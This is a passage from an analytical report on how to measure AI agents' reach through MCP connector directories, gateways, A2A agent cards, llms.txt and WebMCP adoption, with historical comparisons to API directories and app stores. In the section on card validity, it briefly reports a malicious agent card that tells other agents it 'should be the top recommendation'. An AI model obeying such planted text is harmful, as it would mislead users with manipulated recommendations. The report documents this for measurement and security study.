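The total also combines plugins with connectors. A plugin is a bundle of tools, written instructions and integrations that a user installs together, and some plugins don't connect to anything. For example, one of the 539 plugins in Anthropic's *Add new capabilities to Claude* gives Claude guidance on designing web pages. Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* separately counts 1,227 connectors. Neither page has a date, and Anthropic has not divided the 9,000 into plugins and connectors, so the current number of connectors could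 be from a couple of thousand to most of the total.

#### Getting in

When a developer submits a server to Claude's directory, the server first goes through an automatic scan. If it passes, Anthropic lists it by default with the label "Community". Anthropic may later select servers that seem especially useful, have reviewers test each tool, and change the label to "Verified". Anthropic warns that this review is not a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards.

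Some of the rules affect what the count means:

- Connectors may not transfer money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets.
- One tool may not both read and change data through a general request. The developer has to split it into separate tools, so the same server can have more tools in this directory than elsewhere.
- Every tool needs a safety label. Afsar found none on 58.8% of the tools in a random draw from the official registry.

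Anthropic requires `destructiveHint` on tools that "modify or delete data", while the MCP specification reserves it for tools that may delete or overwrite something. A tool that adds a line to a customer's record would be destructive under Anthropic's definition but perhaps not under the specification's, so labels applied under the two definitions can't simply be pooled.

The ban on moving money applies only to connectors in the directory. A user who has a server's web address can add it to the assistant as a custom connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed. In principle, users could do this with most of the 1,578 payment servers that Stein counted.

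OpenAI opened ChatGPT's directory to outside developers in December 2025, announcing the change in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). It calls the entries apps and reviews each one before listing it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third-party devs* (2025). At launch, OpenAI banned gambling, adult content and the sale of digital goods, as eWeek's *ChatGPT Just Became an App Store. Here's What You Need to Know* reported. There seems to be no published figure for the directory's current size.

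The French company Mistral offers over 60 ready-made connectors, according to its *Bringing more control over your connectors* (June 2026). Claude's total is 150 times larger, but Mistral customers can also connect any other MCP server, so the ratio mostly reflects whether a company lets outsiders add to its list.

#### The ones people choose

In late October, the ten most popular connectors in Claude's marketplace were Google Drive, Gmail, Google Calendar, Canva, Microsoft 365, Notion, Figma, Slack, Atlassian and HubSpot. A prediction market and a web search service rank highest on Smithery's list, which mostly serves developers, so popularity among developers is a bad guide to what office workers connect.

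Those ten entries also cover 16 named products, because the Microsoft 365 connector includes SharePoint, OneDrive, Outlook and Teams, and the Atlassian one includes at least four products. All ten connect to systems that can hold private or internal work, and several can send messages or edit records. A new permission on one of these connectors would probably change an ordinary user's reach more than adding another 7,000 entries to the marketplace.

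### From a listing to a working connection

On Claude's business plans, several people must act before a connector works. Anthropic describes who may add one, and the review criteria determine which calls need approval.

| Step | Who acts | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | The developer submits the server and Anthropic accepts it | Anyone |
| Adding | An Owner of the organisation's account adds the connector | The organisation and Anthropic |
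| Signing in | Each member connects with their own account at the service | Anthropic and the service |
| Reading | Nobody has to approve a call | Anthropic and the connector's developer |
| Changing data | The user approves the call when Claude asks | Anthropic and the connector's developer |

On the Enterprise plan, an organisation can also let other members add connectors. On the Team plan, a member without that right sees a "Request" button, which refers the decision to the Owners.

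A member also needs to sign in to the outside service with an account there. According to Anthropic's *Use the connectors directory to extend Claude's capabilities*, Claude can access only what that account is allowed to see.

Suppose a company with 1,000 staff adds 20 connectors, and 300 people sign in to four each. The three counts are then 9,000 directory entries, 20 added connectors and 1,200 connections. If the Owner adds 80 more connectors and nobody signs in to them, the number of added connectors rises fivefold, but the agents can reach nothing new. The extra connectors might matter later, because Claude suggests connectors to members from those their organisation has added.

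Administrators can also allow only some of a connector's tools. Mistral lets them switch individual tools on or off for the whole organisation or for one workspace. An administrator could keep a tool that reads tickets and remove the one that closes them, and the connector count would not change.

#### How many are switched on

There are very few public figures on connector use. Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors* mentions over 300 third-party connectors that "millions of people" use every day. This shows that use is large, but it isn't broken down by person or connector, so ten connectors might account for nearly all of it.

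Most MCP users have between two and seven servers set up, according to a Zuplo survey reported by Nordic APIs. The respondents worked with the protocol, so a typical employee with an assistant may well have fewer.

Better numbers exist, but they are private. A developer gets a dashboard for each connector that shows the server's health and how often agents use its tools. Diario TI's *Anthropic centraliza la publicación de plugins para Claude en un nuevo portal* (2026) describes the dashboard for plugins, which shows installations and active accounts. Each developer sees only their own figures. Anthropic could publish the whole distribution, but at present its directory only ranks connectors by use, which doesn't show whether the first connector has twice as many users as the tenth or a thousand times as many.

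Anyone who does get the data could mistake a provider's change of server address for a shift away from listed connectors, and also for growth. When the server moves, existing users stay on the old address, and Claude relabels their connection as "custom". If they then add the connector again from the directory without removing the first, they have two connections to one service.

### Private registries and gateways

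The software behind the official MCP registry is open, and companies were also adopting it for internal projects within the protocol's first year, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. A private registry gives employees, or the AI applications on their machines, a list of servers the organisation has approved.

San Francisco's city government has a connector list that outsiders can read. Its 11 entries are all dated 9 May 2026 and are for software from well-known suppliers, including GitHub, Slack, Figma and Snowflake. None is for one of the city's own systems, such as a permit database. The list appears to be of approved public software. If so, it would be a mistake to count its entries as hidden servers.

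The 11 entries in the list represent at least 52 servers, because one entry describes more than 30 servers for Amazon's cloud and another describes 13 from Cloudflare. The list also includes Microsoft's server for controlling a browser, which could reach far more than the other ten entries combined. The list doesn't show whether any city employee has connected any of these servers.

#### One address for many servers

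A gateway is a program that sits between AI applications and an organisation's servers. When an application requests a list of tools, the gateway checks the requester's identity, gathers the tools from the servers behind it and returns those the requester may use. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway forwards the request to the right server and records it.

*State of MCP, mid-2026 snapshot* (Chi, 2026) says that nobody serious runs MCP servers in production without a gateway. Chi writes for Archestra, which makes a gateway, and the word "serious" makes it possible to dismiss any exception. The paper is more useful on how companies use gateways, which is to set rules for each tool. For example, a company can let agents read a GitHub issue but not delete a repository.

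As with Cloudflare's portals, someone counting from outside sees one server, however many are behind the gateway, or none if the gateway is inside the company's network. The gateway's log is about the best record of reach an organisation can have, because it shows which tools each person's agent may call and which it has called.

#### Central sign-on

Ordinary sign-in makes each employee visit each service and accept its terms of access. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves that decision to the company. Soria Parra and Delimarsky date it to June 2026, though Chi wrote about it in May as already available, probably in an earlier version. It works roughly like this:

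1. The employee signs in to the AI application through the company's identity provider, the service that handles its staff logins.
2. The application asks the identity provider for a signed statement that this employee may use a certain MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy and either issues the statement or refuses.
4. The application exchanges the statement for an access token, with which it can call the server.

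Employees no longer have to click through a consent page for each server, so connections are a poorer sign of demand. A company with 5,000 employees could approve 20 servers for everyone in one afternoon, creating the equivalent of 100,000 connections that nobody had asked for. The same system lets an auditor see in one policy which employees may use which servers, which was hard to find out before.

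### Estimating what nobody lists

#### Surveys

Orosz and Nilsson gathered answers from 46 software engineers who build and use MCP servers at work. The answers describe well what companies build, but they can't show how common these servers are, because the sample left out people who don't use MCP.

The strongest claim in their article comes from Jeremiah Lowin, whose company Prefect sells to teams that build MCP servers. He says that almost every team Prefect now talks to serves colleagues in its own company, and that the median MCP user wants to query the company's data warehouse. A firm with those customers would see mostly internal servers even if most servers elsewhere were public. But Lowin says Prefect had expected companies to launch public servers, so he isn't just repeating a sales plan.

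Half of the respondents to Zuplo's survey called security and access control their main challenge, 38% said security worries were blocking wider adoption, and 24% ran servers without authentication. These figures call for more caution because Zuplo recommends its own gateway for security and access control, and its own login support for servers without authentication.

There were nearly 100 respondents, so random error alone would put the 24% somewhere between about 17% and 33%. The way Zuplo found them is a bigger worry, because it could have biased the figure in either direction. People with security problems have a reason to be in touch with a company that sells gateways, which would make the figure too high. But Zuplo looked for people with a strong understanding of MCP, and beginners probably leave more servers open, which would make it too low.

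Even a fair sample could give a poor estimate of the total number of internal servers. If, out of 1,000 companies, 990 have two servers each and ten have 500 each, the total is 6,980. A random sample of 100 companies has about a 35% chance of missing all ten large ones, which would give an estimate of 2,000. If the sample includes two of them, the estimate is nearly 12,000. A useful survey would have to include all the largest companies and sample only the rest.

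#### SDK downloads

It's tempting to take the 700 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, subtract what public servers can explain, and call the remainder private. The remainder would have to be converted into servers, and that step fails. Even if private servers accounted for every download, the answer would depend on how often their build systems fetch the kit:

$$\frac{700 \text{ million}}{30{,}000 \text{ a month}} \approx 23{,}000 \text{ servers}, \qquad \frac{700 \text{ million}}{30 \text{ a month}} \approx 23 \text{ million servers}$$

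The first assumes a thousand fetches a day for each server and the second assumes one, and both rates are possible for real software projects. The result isn't an upper limit either, because many large companies keep their own copies of public packages, so their servers may add nothing to the public total.

#### Scans

Internet scans give a lower limit on the number of internal servers. In April 2026, Censys found roughly 9,000 more services than the official registry's total, and some of these were surely internal servers exposed by accident. But scans find only the badly protected internal servers, which may be tests with no real data or serious systems whose owners made a mistake. Their privileges therefore don't indicate what privileges the undetected servers have.

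#### Telemetry

A gateway company could count the servers behind its product exactly. That count would be a lower limit on the number of internal servers, and more reliable than a survey. It would miss servers that employees run on their laptops. Companies that buy gateways are also likely to have more servers than others, so extrapolating from them to all companies would give too high a total.

Gateway companies have published little of this. The 900 servers in Chi's article are entries in Archestra's catalogue, not a measure of what its customers use. The catalogue had nearly 900 entries in September 2025 and about 900 in May 2026, while other lists grew fast.

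The makers of assistants are in a better position to count unlisted servers. Custom connectors in Claude run on the same infrastructure as listed ones, so Anthropic could count the distinct addresses that its users have added by hand. Removing those that appear in any public list, and the old addresses of directory connectors that Claude has relabelled, would leave a minimum count of the unlisted remote servers that people connect. I/O logs at the outside services would be less useful because, as Chi points out, a service receives a user's token or a shared one and has no standard way to tell whether the person or an agent made the request.

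### Authority per server

Hidden servers probably carry more authority on average than public ones because a larger share of them is in use. People build internal servers because colleagues need them, whereas most public servers have hardly any users. Suppose 50 of 1,000 public servers are connected, and 80 of 100 internal ones. If each connected server has a privilege score of 100 and the rest score 0, the average is 5 for public servers and 80 for internal ones. That is a 16-fold difference, even though connected servers have the same score in both groups.

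Servers inside organisations also handle different data from those in a registry. Engineers who wrote to Orosz and Nilsson describe servers for customers' bookings and refunds at the travel company GetYourGuide, and for the requirements of aircraft under development at an electric aviation company. Many of the servers in a registry look up the weather or public documentation.

What an agent can reach also depends on the connector's credential. Listed connectors usually act under each user's own login, but a custom connector may use one shared credential, which lets Claude reach whatever that credential can access. If a company sets up a shared key to its data warehouse, an intern's agent may be able to read the same tables as the finance director's.

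Much of the evidence also points the other way. Most of the internally built servers in Orosz and Nilsson's examples seem only to read. They find documentation, look up which team owns a service, or fetch error reports. A clear exception is a server at the payments company Razorpay that puts software into operation. Nordic APIs describes how Workato, an automation company, gave its 1,000 employees read-only servers first. (It credits them with 700% growth in use of Claude, but a rise from 150–200 chats a day to about 1,000 is 400–570%.)

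Under the four-factor score, a tool that reads private data across a whole organisation without approval gets 1 × 10 × 10 × 1 = 100, while a tool that sends mail from one person's account without approval gets 300. So an internal server can be important because of whose data it opens and still score below an ordinary mail connector. Some internal servers also duplicate public ones. One engineer's company uses only servers it wrote itself. Its servers for GitHub and Jira connect agents to systems they could already reach through the public versions.

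Internal teams can build in better checks, too. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user to confirm something in the middle of a call. Lowin says most applications don't support it, so a public server can't depend on it, but a company that chooses both the server and the application can.

The mean could even favour public servers. If a million people have connected the Gmail connector, that one listing gives access to a million mailboxes, far more than any company's internal server. The claim is therefore much safer for the median server than for the mean, because the median public server probably has no regular users.

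Testing this would require records from the gateways or identity providers of a fair sample of companies, showing for each internal server which tools can change data, whose credential they use and how many people can call them. Public servers offer a rough comparison for the share of tools that can change data. In a study by the research firm Bloomberry, cited by Nordic APIs, 25% of 4,126 tools could write data and another 23% were unclear, so the true share is between 25% and 48%. If the share for internal servers were well below that range and nearly all of them used the employee's own login, the case for their greater authority would rest mostly on the fact that people use them.

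## Agent-to-agent endpoints and discovery files on websites

An agent without a tool for a system can still affect that system by asking another agent to act. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for such requests in April 2025. As with MCP, researchers can count A2A agents, because an agent that accepts outside tasks normally has a description at a fixed address on its operator's website. Website owners publish several other files for agents, though some only suggest what the agents should read.

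### Passing on a task

The description, or agent card, has eight required fields, according to Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, including the agent's name, its skills and the addresses where it accepts tasks. A sign-in method is optional. In a hypothetical case, a user asks a travel assistant for two nights in Lisbon, and a hotel chain runs a booking agent:

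1. The assistant gets the hotel chain's web address from the user, a registry or its own settings, because A2A has no search function.
2. It fetches the card from `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the chain's site.
3. Its model reads the card and decides whether the booking agent suits the job.
4. The assistant signs in by a method listed in the card and sends a message with the city and dates.
5. The booking agent opens a task, whose status the assistant can check. It uses its own tools to reserve a room and take payment.
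6. It returns the confirmation as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output. Other agents may then use that output or pass it on, as *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes.

The assistant has booked a room and spent money without a tool for either. If the hotel chain gives its agent a tool that cancels bookings, the assistant may be able to cancel bookings too, even though nobody has changed the assistant or the card.

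The card does not list the booking agent's tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes "opaque execution", under which agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. The software company Storyteq tells readers of its documentation not to expect tool or permission fields in its cards. Someone who collected every card on the web would therefore know what each agent claims to do, but not which systems it can change.

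### Reach through other agents

Reach is transitive when an agent gains the effects of another agent's tools, including effects that the second agent gets from a third. If $D_x$ is the set of triples that agent *x* can use directly, its total reach is

$$T_x = D_x \cup \bigcup_{y} \left( T_y \cap F_{xy} \right)$$

Here *y* ranges over the agents that *x* can send tasks to, and $F_{xy}$ is the set of triples that *y* will use at *x*'s request. The booking agent acts with the hotel's credentials, so limits on the user's accounts do not apply to it.

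The next table extends the travel example to five agents.

| Agent | Systems its own tools can change | Agents it can send tasks to |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | User's calendar | Agency A, Agency B |
| Agency A | Agency A's customer file | Hotel agent, taxi agent |
| Agency B | Agency B's customer file | Hotel agent |
| Hotel agent | Hotel reservations, payment service | None |
| Taxi agent | Taxi dispatch, payment service | None |

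Counting endpoints understates the assistant's reach. It is connected to two endpoints, but through them it can affect five systems besides the calendar: two customer files, the hotel reservations, the taxi dispatch and the payment service.

Adding up the systems along every route overstates how many the agent can reach. The routes through Agency A lead to five systems and those through Agency B to three, which makes nine with the calendar. But this total counts the hotel reservations twice and the payment service three times, so there are six distinct systems.

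The assistant can also gain endpoints without reaching more systems. If it connects to ten more agencies that keep no records and forward every request to the hotel agent, it will have 12 endpoints and still reach six systems.

Six is the maximum because each agent can refuse requests. If both agencies let outsiders search but not book, the assistant can change only the calendar. The true figure is between one and six, but an analyst cannot determine it from the cards because they do not include each agent's rules.

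### Files for reading and files for acting

| File or interface | What it contains | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| llms.txt | A summary of the site and links to its main pages | Read pages that were already public |
| API catalog | A list of the site's APIs and their documentation | Find an API, and call it with any key it requires |
| MCP server card | The identity and address of an MCP server | Connect and request the tool list |
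| A2A agent card | An agent's skills, addresses and sign-in method | Send a task |
| WebMCP | Functions that a web page offers | Call them while the page is open |

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt in 2024. According to Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of the web, the file "grants nothing and blocks nothing". It adds no triples to an agent's reach but may help the agent succeed. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* by Jesus and Morrison describes a test in which an agent answered technical questions from several companies' documentation. With Cloudflare's documentation, the agent used 31% fewer tokens and found the right answer 66% faster than on the average site. Cloudflare ran the test and had improved its own documentation in several ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of llms.txt.

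An MCP server card lets an agent find a server without a registry. *MCP Server Cards* (Tiwari, 2026) explains that the card deliberately omits the server's tools because an agent should request the current list from the server. Counting cards therefore cannot show how many tools the servers offer.

Even finding the cards is difficult. *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism* (Serra, 2026) proposed a different file name and a record in the domain name system. The official format became final on 6 October 2026, according to Lumar's *MCP server card*. The format reserves a location next to the server's own address but lets owners put the file elsewhere, so a crawler that checks one fixed path on each website can miss cards that follow the standard.

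Brosset (2026) explains that WebMCP lets a page register JavaScript functions, which the browser presents to an agent as tools. On a travel site, the agent could call a search function with the dates instead of filling in the form. A browser agent could usually have made the same search by clicking, so WebMCP mainly makes success more likely. It lets the agent do something new when the page registers operations that aren't available through its buttons.

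WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome (2026) announced a public trial in version 149, and Tiwari (2026), in *WebMCP in 2026*, reports that it runs through version 156. Firefox and Safari had not committed to the feature by late August. The property through which pages register tools had also been renamed, so a crawler that searches page code for the old name would miss newer pages.

### How many agents have a card

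Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 36.1 million registered domains from Common Crawl's March 2026 index and requested a card from each. They kept responses that contained all eight fields required by version 1.0 of the protocol. This left 310 valid cards, or about nine per million domains.

The web probably has more cards than that. Version 1.0 moved an agent's address to a different field, so a working agent with an older card would fail the check. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the card's location also changed in July 2025. Other operators put their cards behind a login. Corti, a healthcare AI company, requires a token to fetch one.

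The figure also doesn't show how many endpoints work, because the researchers read the cards without sending the agents any tasks. Lumar's *A2A agent card* describes a scanner that checks whether the address in a card exists, but gives no totals. There seems to be no public census of A2A endpoints that respond.

Cards are more common in samples of companies that already serve software developers or agents. API Evangelist (2026), a consultancy, found 65 cards among 22,341 entries in the APIs.io catalogue. x402station's *We graded every x402 endpoint with Cloudflare's agent-readiness scanner* covers 392 hosts that sell to agents through x402, a standard for paying for individual web requests.

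| Sample | Source | With a card | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.1 million registered domains | Guirao Aguilera and colleagues | 310, all valid | 0.0009% |
| 22,341 catalogue entries | API Evangelist | 65, of which 10 valid | 0.29% |
| 392 hosts that sell to agents | x402station | 4 | 1.0% |

The share in the last row is over 1,000 times that in the first, so an adoption rate means little without its sample. The rate also depends on the test for validity. If 10 in 65 cards were valid across the whole web, there would be about 1,700 invalid cards alongside the 310 valid ones, though ten cards are a weak basis for that estimate.

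A valid card can still mislead. A cryptographic signature can prove who published it, but not that its claims are true. Two people independently read all 310 cards and, after settling their disagreements, judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for an agent that analyses cryptocurrency, contained a message telling other agents that it "should be the top recommendation".

#### Supporters and endpoints

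The Agentic AI Foundation reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, and Lumar lists agent platforms from Microsoft, Amazon and Google that include it. Customers of such platforms can build A2A agents, but they may build thousands or none, so the number of supporting organisations does not indicate the number of endpoints.

A public crawl may miss many A2A agents. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes agents that find each other inside one company, between known partners, or within a group of organisations that have agreed to trust one another. It does not measure how common these arrangements are.

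### Crawls for the other files

Published estimates of llms.txt adoption range from under 0.005% of all websites to 28% of the domains in one sample. Common Crawl cites the lowest figure, which comes from the company Sistrix. The highest comes from *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026), which covers domains that use the analytics service of Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. PPC Land (2026) reports that the company Originality.ai found the file on 36,120 of more than three million sites in May 2026, up from 4,088 in June 2025. Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) covers the most popular domains on 18 September.

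| Sample | Source | Share with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3 million sites | Originality.ai, via PPC Land | About 1.2% |
| Top 10,000 domains | Rankability | 8.3% |
| Top 1,000 domains | Rankability | 9.3% |
| 137,210 domains using Ahrefs analytics | Linehan | 28% |

Linehan treats 28% as an upper limit for the web because Ahrefs customers know more about search engines than most site owners do. Rankability's count also includes sites with only llms-full.txt, a longer companion file. Its figures are minimums because it could not get a clear result for 4,211 of the top 10,000 domains, some of which blocked the check. The true share is about 14% if those sites resemble the rest and 50% if all of them have either file.

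Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* examined 598,298 responses with the right file name and format and found that 2.4% were empty. Some website builders, including Wix, now generate the file automatically, so part of the growth may not reflect site owners' decisions.

MCP server cards were much rarer. In April 2026, Jesus and Morrison scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out categories such as advertising servers, and found server cards and API catalogs on fewer than 15 sites in total. x402station's scan of 392 sellers' hosts found more server cards, on 29 hosts (7.4%). Both scans checked a path that the final standard permits but does not recommend.

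For WebMCP, Web Platform DX's *navigator.modelContext* lists use at about 0.000% of page loads, which with normal rounding means fewer than one load in 200,000. The page tracks the property's old name and lists no browser that supports it, so the figure is weak evidence of how much WebMCP was used during Chrome's trial.

### Whether agents fetch the files

Linehan also examined server logs, which record each request to a site. About 38,000 of the domains had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. The remaining 1,100 or so received about 22,000 requests between them:

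- Named AI tools made 19.5% of the requests. This includes the 10.5% that came from AI agents and the crawlers that serve them.
- Tools and researchers that study llms.txt made 12%.
- Bots that Linehan could not identify made 14.9%.
- People made 4%.

Most of the other requests came from search crawlers and website-auditing tools. Bots classed as agents made 2,302 requests, or about two a month for each file fetched at least once. Even if every unidentified bot were an agent, agents would account for only a quarter of the requests. An agent may also fetch a file without using it.

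The average may hide heavier use on some sites. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetched the files more often than any AI search bot. Linehan did not test whether Claude Code's requests were concentrated on software documentation, where a list of pages would be most useful.

AI bots made no requests for llms.txt on sites that lacked it. They seem to fetch the file when a link or an instruction leads them to it, rather than checking every site. API Evangelist similarly argues that agents in general mostly reach whatever a developer has connected by hand.

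Agent cards may be different, since Lumar reports that crawlers request them even from sites that have none. But some of those requests come from people counting cards. The search by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues alone would have left a request in the logs of up to 36 million sites. Chromium's developers planned to record how often agents use WebMCP tools during the trial, according to *Intent to Experiment*. Those records would be better evidence of use than a crawl, if Google published them.

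### Reading the presence or absence of a file

A file that offers actions is fairly good evidence that a site's owner is willing to let agents use it. API Evangelist argues that nobody else can fake an agent card, because the provider has to serve it from its own host. An entry in an MCP registry is weaker evidence, since an outside developer can write a server for a company's service without asking the company.

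However, site owners do not always remove old files. squirrelscan's *MCP and A2A manifests under .well-known* describes a check for `ai-plugin.json`, a file left over from ChatGPT plugins. A survey of that file today would count sites whose owners published it for a product that no longer exists.

The absence of a file is much weaker evidence. All 392 hosts in x402station's scan sell to agents, yet only six passed the scanner's check for x402. Based on that check alone, the other 98.5% would seem closed to agents.

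A browser agent can still visit a site that has no discovery file, unless the site blocks automated visitors. Jesus and Morrison observe that when a site gives agents no sign-in method of their own, some people let an agent use a browser where the person is already logged in. A site owner who publishes nothing for agents may therefore have fewer agents on the site, but each may have the user's full rights.

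## What API directories and app store counts measured

Long before MCP, people used the totals of public software lists to judge how fast a field was growing. For some of these lists, later data show how well the totals measured that growth. One was ProgrammableWeb, a directory of web APIs that John Musser founded in 2005. Many MCP servers now wrap APIs of this kind.

### ProgrammableWeb's 24,000 APIs

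Lane (2011) noted in *Programmable Web* that the directory took more than three years to list its first 1,000 APIs, under two years to add the next thousand and about nine months to add the third. When the software company MuleSoft bought the directory in 2013, its announcement quoted a claim that the number of APIs was growing "exponentially". At the start of 2020 the directory listed more than 22,000, which DEVOPSdigest took as a sign of a "booming ecosystem". By then, conference speakers had regularly shown a chart of the rising total for a decade, according to API Evangelist's *Growth in the Number of API Collections Over the Last Five Years* (2020).

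The directory grew nearly linearly from March 2011 to the end of 2019. It gained about 2,200 APIs a year on average, and Nordic APIs reports just under 2,000 for 2015. The same article cites a 2012 forecast of 30,000 APIs by 2016. The directory had only just passed 24,000 in 2021, according to Nordic APIs' *20 Impressive API Economy Statistics*, and its owners closed it the following year.

Many of the listed APIs had stopped working. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Correction and Evolution Analysis of the ProgrammableWeb Service Ecosystem*, looked for closure notices in the descriptions and then sent requests to the remaining addresses, repeating the test three times. They counted an API as dead only if its address was unreachable or returned a "not found" error, so some broken ones probably passed. Only 10,534 APIs (44.7%) were live. The directory had marked 1,934 as closed but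 still listed another 11,111 dead ones as available, so 8% of entries were labeled dead when at least 55% were.

Well-known APIs had the same problem. *RESTful or RESTless* (2019) set out to survey 45 popular APIs from the directory and had to replace some because their providers had discontinued them.

#### Did the number of live APIs fall?

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the number of live APIs began to fall after 2014. This is less certain because the directory's closure dates were unusable. Most were clustered in a few short periods, and one was almost six years before the developer submitted the API. The researchers therefore fitted a normal distribution to the lifetimes of APIs that closed between 2018 and 2020, and gave each dead API a random lifetime from it.

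To check that these lifetimes were typical, they traced 200 others by hand and compared the averages. A standard test divides the difference by the uncertainty in the averages, but they divided it by the much larger spread of individual lifetimes, so their result of 0.385 looks reassuringly small. If the two groups had a similar spread, the averages were more than half a standard deviation apart, which is probably too much to be due to chance.

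By a rough calculation, the number of live APIs fell by at most about 12% between the end of 2014 and 2020. There were 22,000 APIs listed at the end of 2019, and about 2,000 had been added in each of the previous five years, so about 12,000 were listed at the end of 2014. If all of those worked, the number of live APIs fell from about 12,000 to 10,534, but if many were already dead, it rose.

The directory also listed mashups, applications that combine several APIs. Additions of mashups stagnated after 2014, while developers kept adding APIs at a steady rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers had moved to phone apps. In that case, the mashup count was also becoming a worse measure of API use, since phone apps can use APIs without being listed as mashups.

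#### What the directory never held

The directory was slow to add new kinds of API. When Liu and colleagues collected their data, it still lacked the speech recognition and image processing APIs that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had been promoting for years. The number of entries could also grow without any new services, as when Facebook's API split into four.

Public API directories were never meant to list private APIs, which outnumber public ones. Postman, a company that makes software for working with APIs, found in its surveys that 14% of organisations' APIs were public in 2023 and 18% in 2024 (*2023 State of the API Report*; *2024 State of API Report*). If those answers are typical, even a complete public directory would have covered only about one API in six.

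Lane (2022), in *ProgrammableWeb is Shutting Down*, described the site as a static directory that he seldom looked at any more. APIs remained in heavy use after it closed. They made up 57% of internet traffic, according to Cloudflare's *2024 API Security & Management Report* (2024), which draws on the traffic that Cloudflare handles. Some of the same interfaces now appear in counts of MCP servers. Developers had generated 15,000 of these servers from public Postman collections (saved sets of API requests), according to Postman's *2025 State of the API Report* (2025).

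### When Google Play lost half its apps

Apple's App Store opened with 500 apps in 2008 (The Decoder, *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*). App store totals can fall because Apple and Google can remove apps. Apple's total fell for the first time in 2017, from 2.2 million apps to 2.1 million, probably because Apple was removing old ones (Price, 2018, *The Number of Apps in Apple's App Store Declined*).

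Google Play had a far larger fall of 47%, from about 3.4 million apps at the start of 2024 to 1.8 million roughly a year later, according to figures from the analytics company Appfigures in heise's *Google cleans up*. Over the same period, Apple's catalogue grew slightly, from 1.6 million to 1.64 million.

In July 2024 Google had announced higher minimum standards, which ruled out apps that crash or won't install and apps that work but do almost nothing, such as one that displays a single background image. Google also attributed the fall to stricter identity checks and compulsory testing for some new developers. These changes may not fully explain the fall, because it began before the announcement, as PhoneArena points out. An EU rule requiring developers to share their addresses may have driven some away, though Apple enforced the same rule without a similar loss.

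Whatever the cause, the episode tests whether app use changes with the app count. 9to5Mac's *Subscriptions carried the app economy as downloads declined in 2025* reports Appfigures' download totals. Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) and ASOMobile's *Mobile App Market Report 2025* provide figures from two other analytics companies.

| Measure | Source | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
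| Apps in Google Play | Appfigures, via heise | Early 2024 to early 2025 | −47% |
| New apps on Google Play | ASOMobile | 2024 to 2025 | +23% |
| Google Play revenue | ASOMobile | 2024 to 2025 | About +13% |
| Downloads, both stores | Appfigures, via 9to5Mac | 2023 to 2025 | −6% |
| Downloads, both stores | Sensor Tower | 2024 to 2025 | +0.8% |
| Hours spent in apps | Sensor Tower | 2024 to 2025 | +3.8% |
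| Apps used per person each month | Sensor Tower | 2024 to 2025 | +5.4% |

The 6% drop in downloads is much smaller than the 47% drop in apps, and downloads were already falling. According to Appfigures, they peaked at 135 billion in 2020 and fell to 113.6 billion by 2023, an average of 5.6% a year. They then fell 3.3% in 2024 and 2.7% in 2025, so the decline slowed while Google's catalogue was shrinking.

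Most of these figures combine the two stores, which raises the possibility that growth at Apple hid a collapse at Google. It could not have hidden a drop of 47%. By ASOMobile's figures, Google Play had 70% of installs in 2025, which would be about 74.5 billion of the 106.9 billion downloads that Appfigures counted that year. If those were the remains of a 47% fall, Google Play would earlier have had

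$$\frac{74.5 \text{ billion}}{1 - 0.47} \approx 141 \text{ billion}$$

downloads a year, more than Appfigures recorded for both stores together in 2023. (The companies' totals differ a lot, so the calculation takes only a share from ASOMobile.)

Google therefore lost nearly half its catalogue without a comparable fall in use, which is strong evidence against using a catalogue's size to measure use. It is weaker evidence that no users were harmed, because a few thousand people could lose an app they depended on without visibly changing a total of 100 billion downloads.

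#### More new apps, hardly more downloads

The count has also risen without a matching rise in use. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) reports 557,000 new apps in Apple's store in 2025, up 24%, after years far below the 2016 peak of more than a million. Tilley (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures that show a rise of 30% in 2025 and 84% year over year in the first quarter of 2026, and thinks AI coding tools are the likely reason. Yet Sensor Tower's figures also show that total downloads grew by less than 1% in 2025.

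People can use only a limited number of apps. In 2025, the average person used 34 a month and about ten a day, out of well over a million in each store. People spent 5.3 trillion hours in apps, nearly 2.5 trillion of them (47%) in social media apps.

Downloads were much less concentrated on Google Play than among MCP servers on npm. ChatGPT, the most downloaded app on Google Play, had 766.7 million installs, or 0.7% of the store's total. The top 13 MCP servers on npm had 79% of MCP server downloads there.

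Usage figures also showed the growth of a new category, AI assistants. Time spent in them rose by 426% in 2025, and they became one of the ten most-used kinds of app. A catalogue count doesn't reflect this use, because it counts ChatGPT as one app, the same as a wallpaper app.

### Small packages that many programs need

Many npm packages also do very little. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites a study that classified 16% of npm packages as trivial, meaning very small or with little function. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) puts the share at 18% and finds that another 1.24% contain only data.

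Google could remove phone apps that show only one background image without affecting other apps, but a tiny package may be part of thousands of programs whose users have never heard of it. When one called left-pad disappeared from npm in March 2016, it caused a major incident because other programs could not be installed without it.

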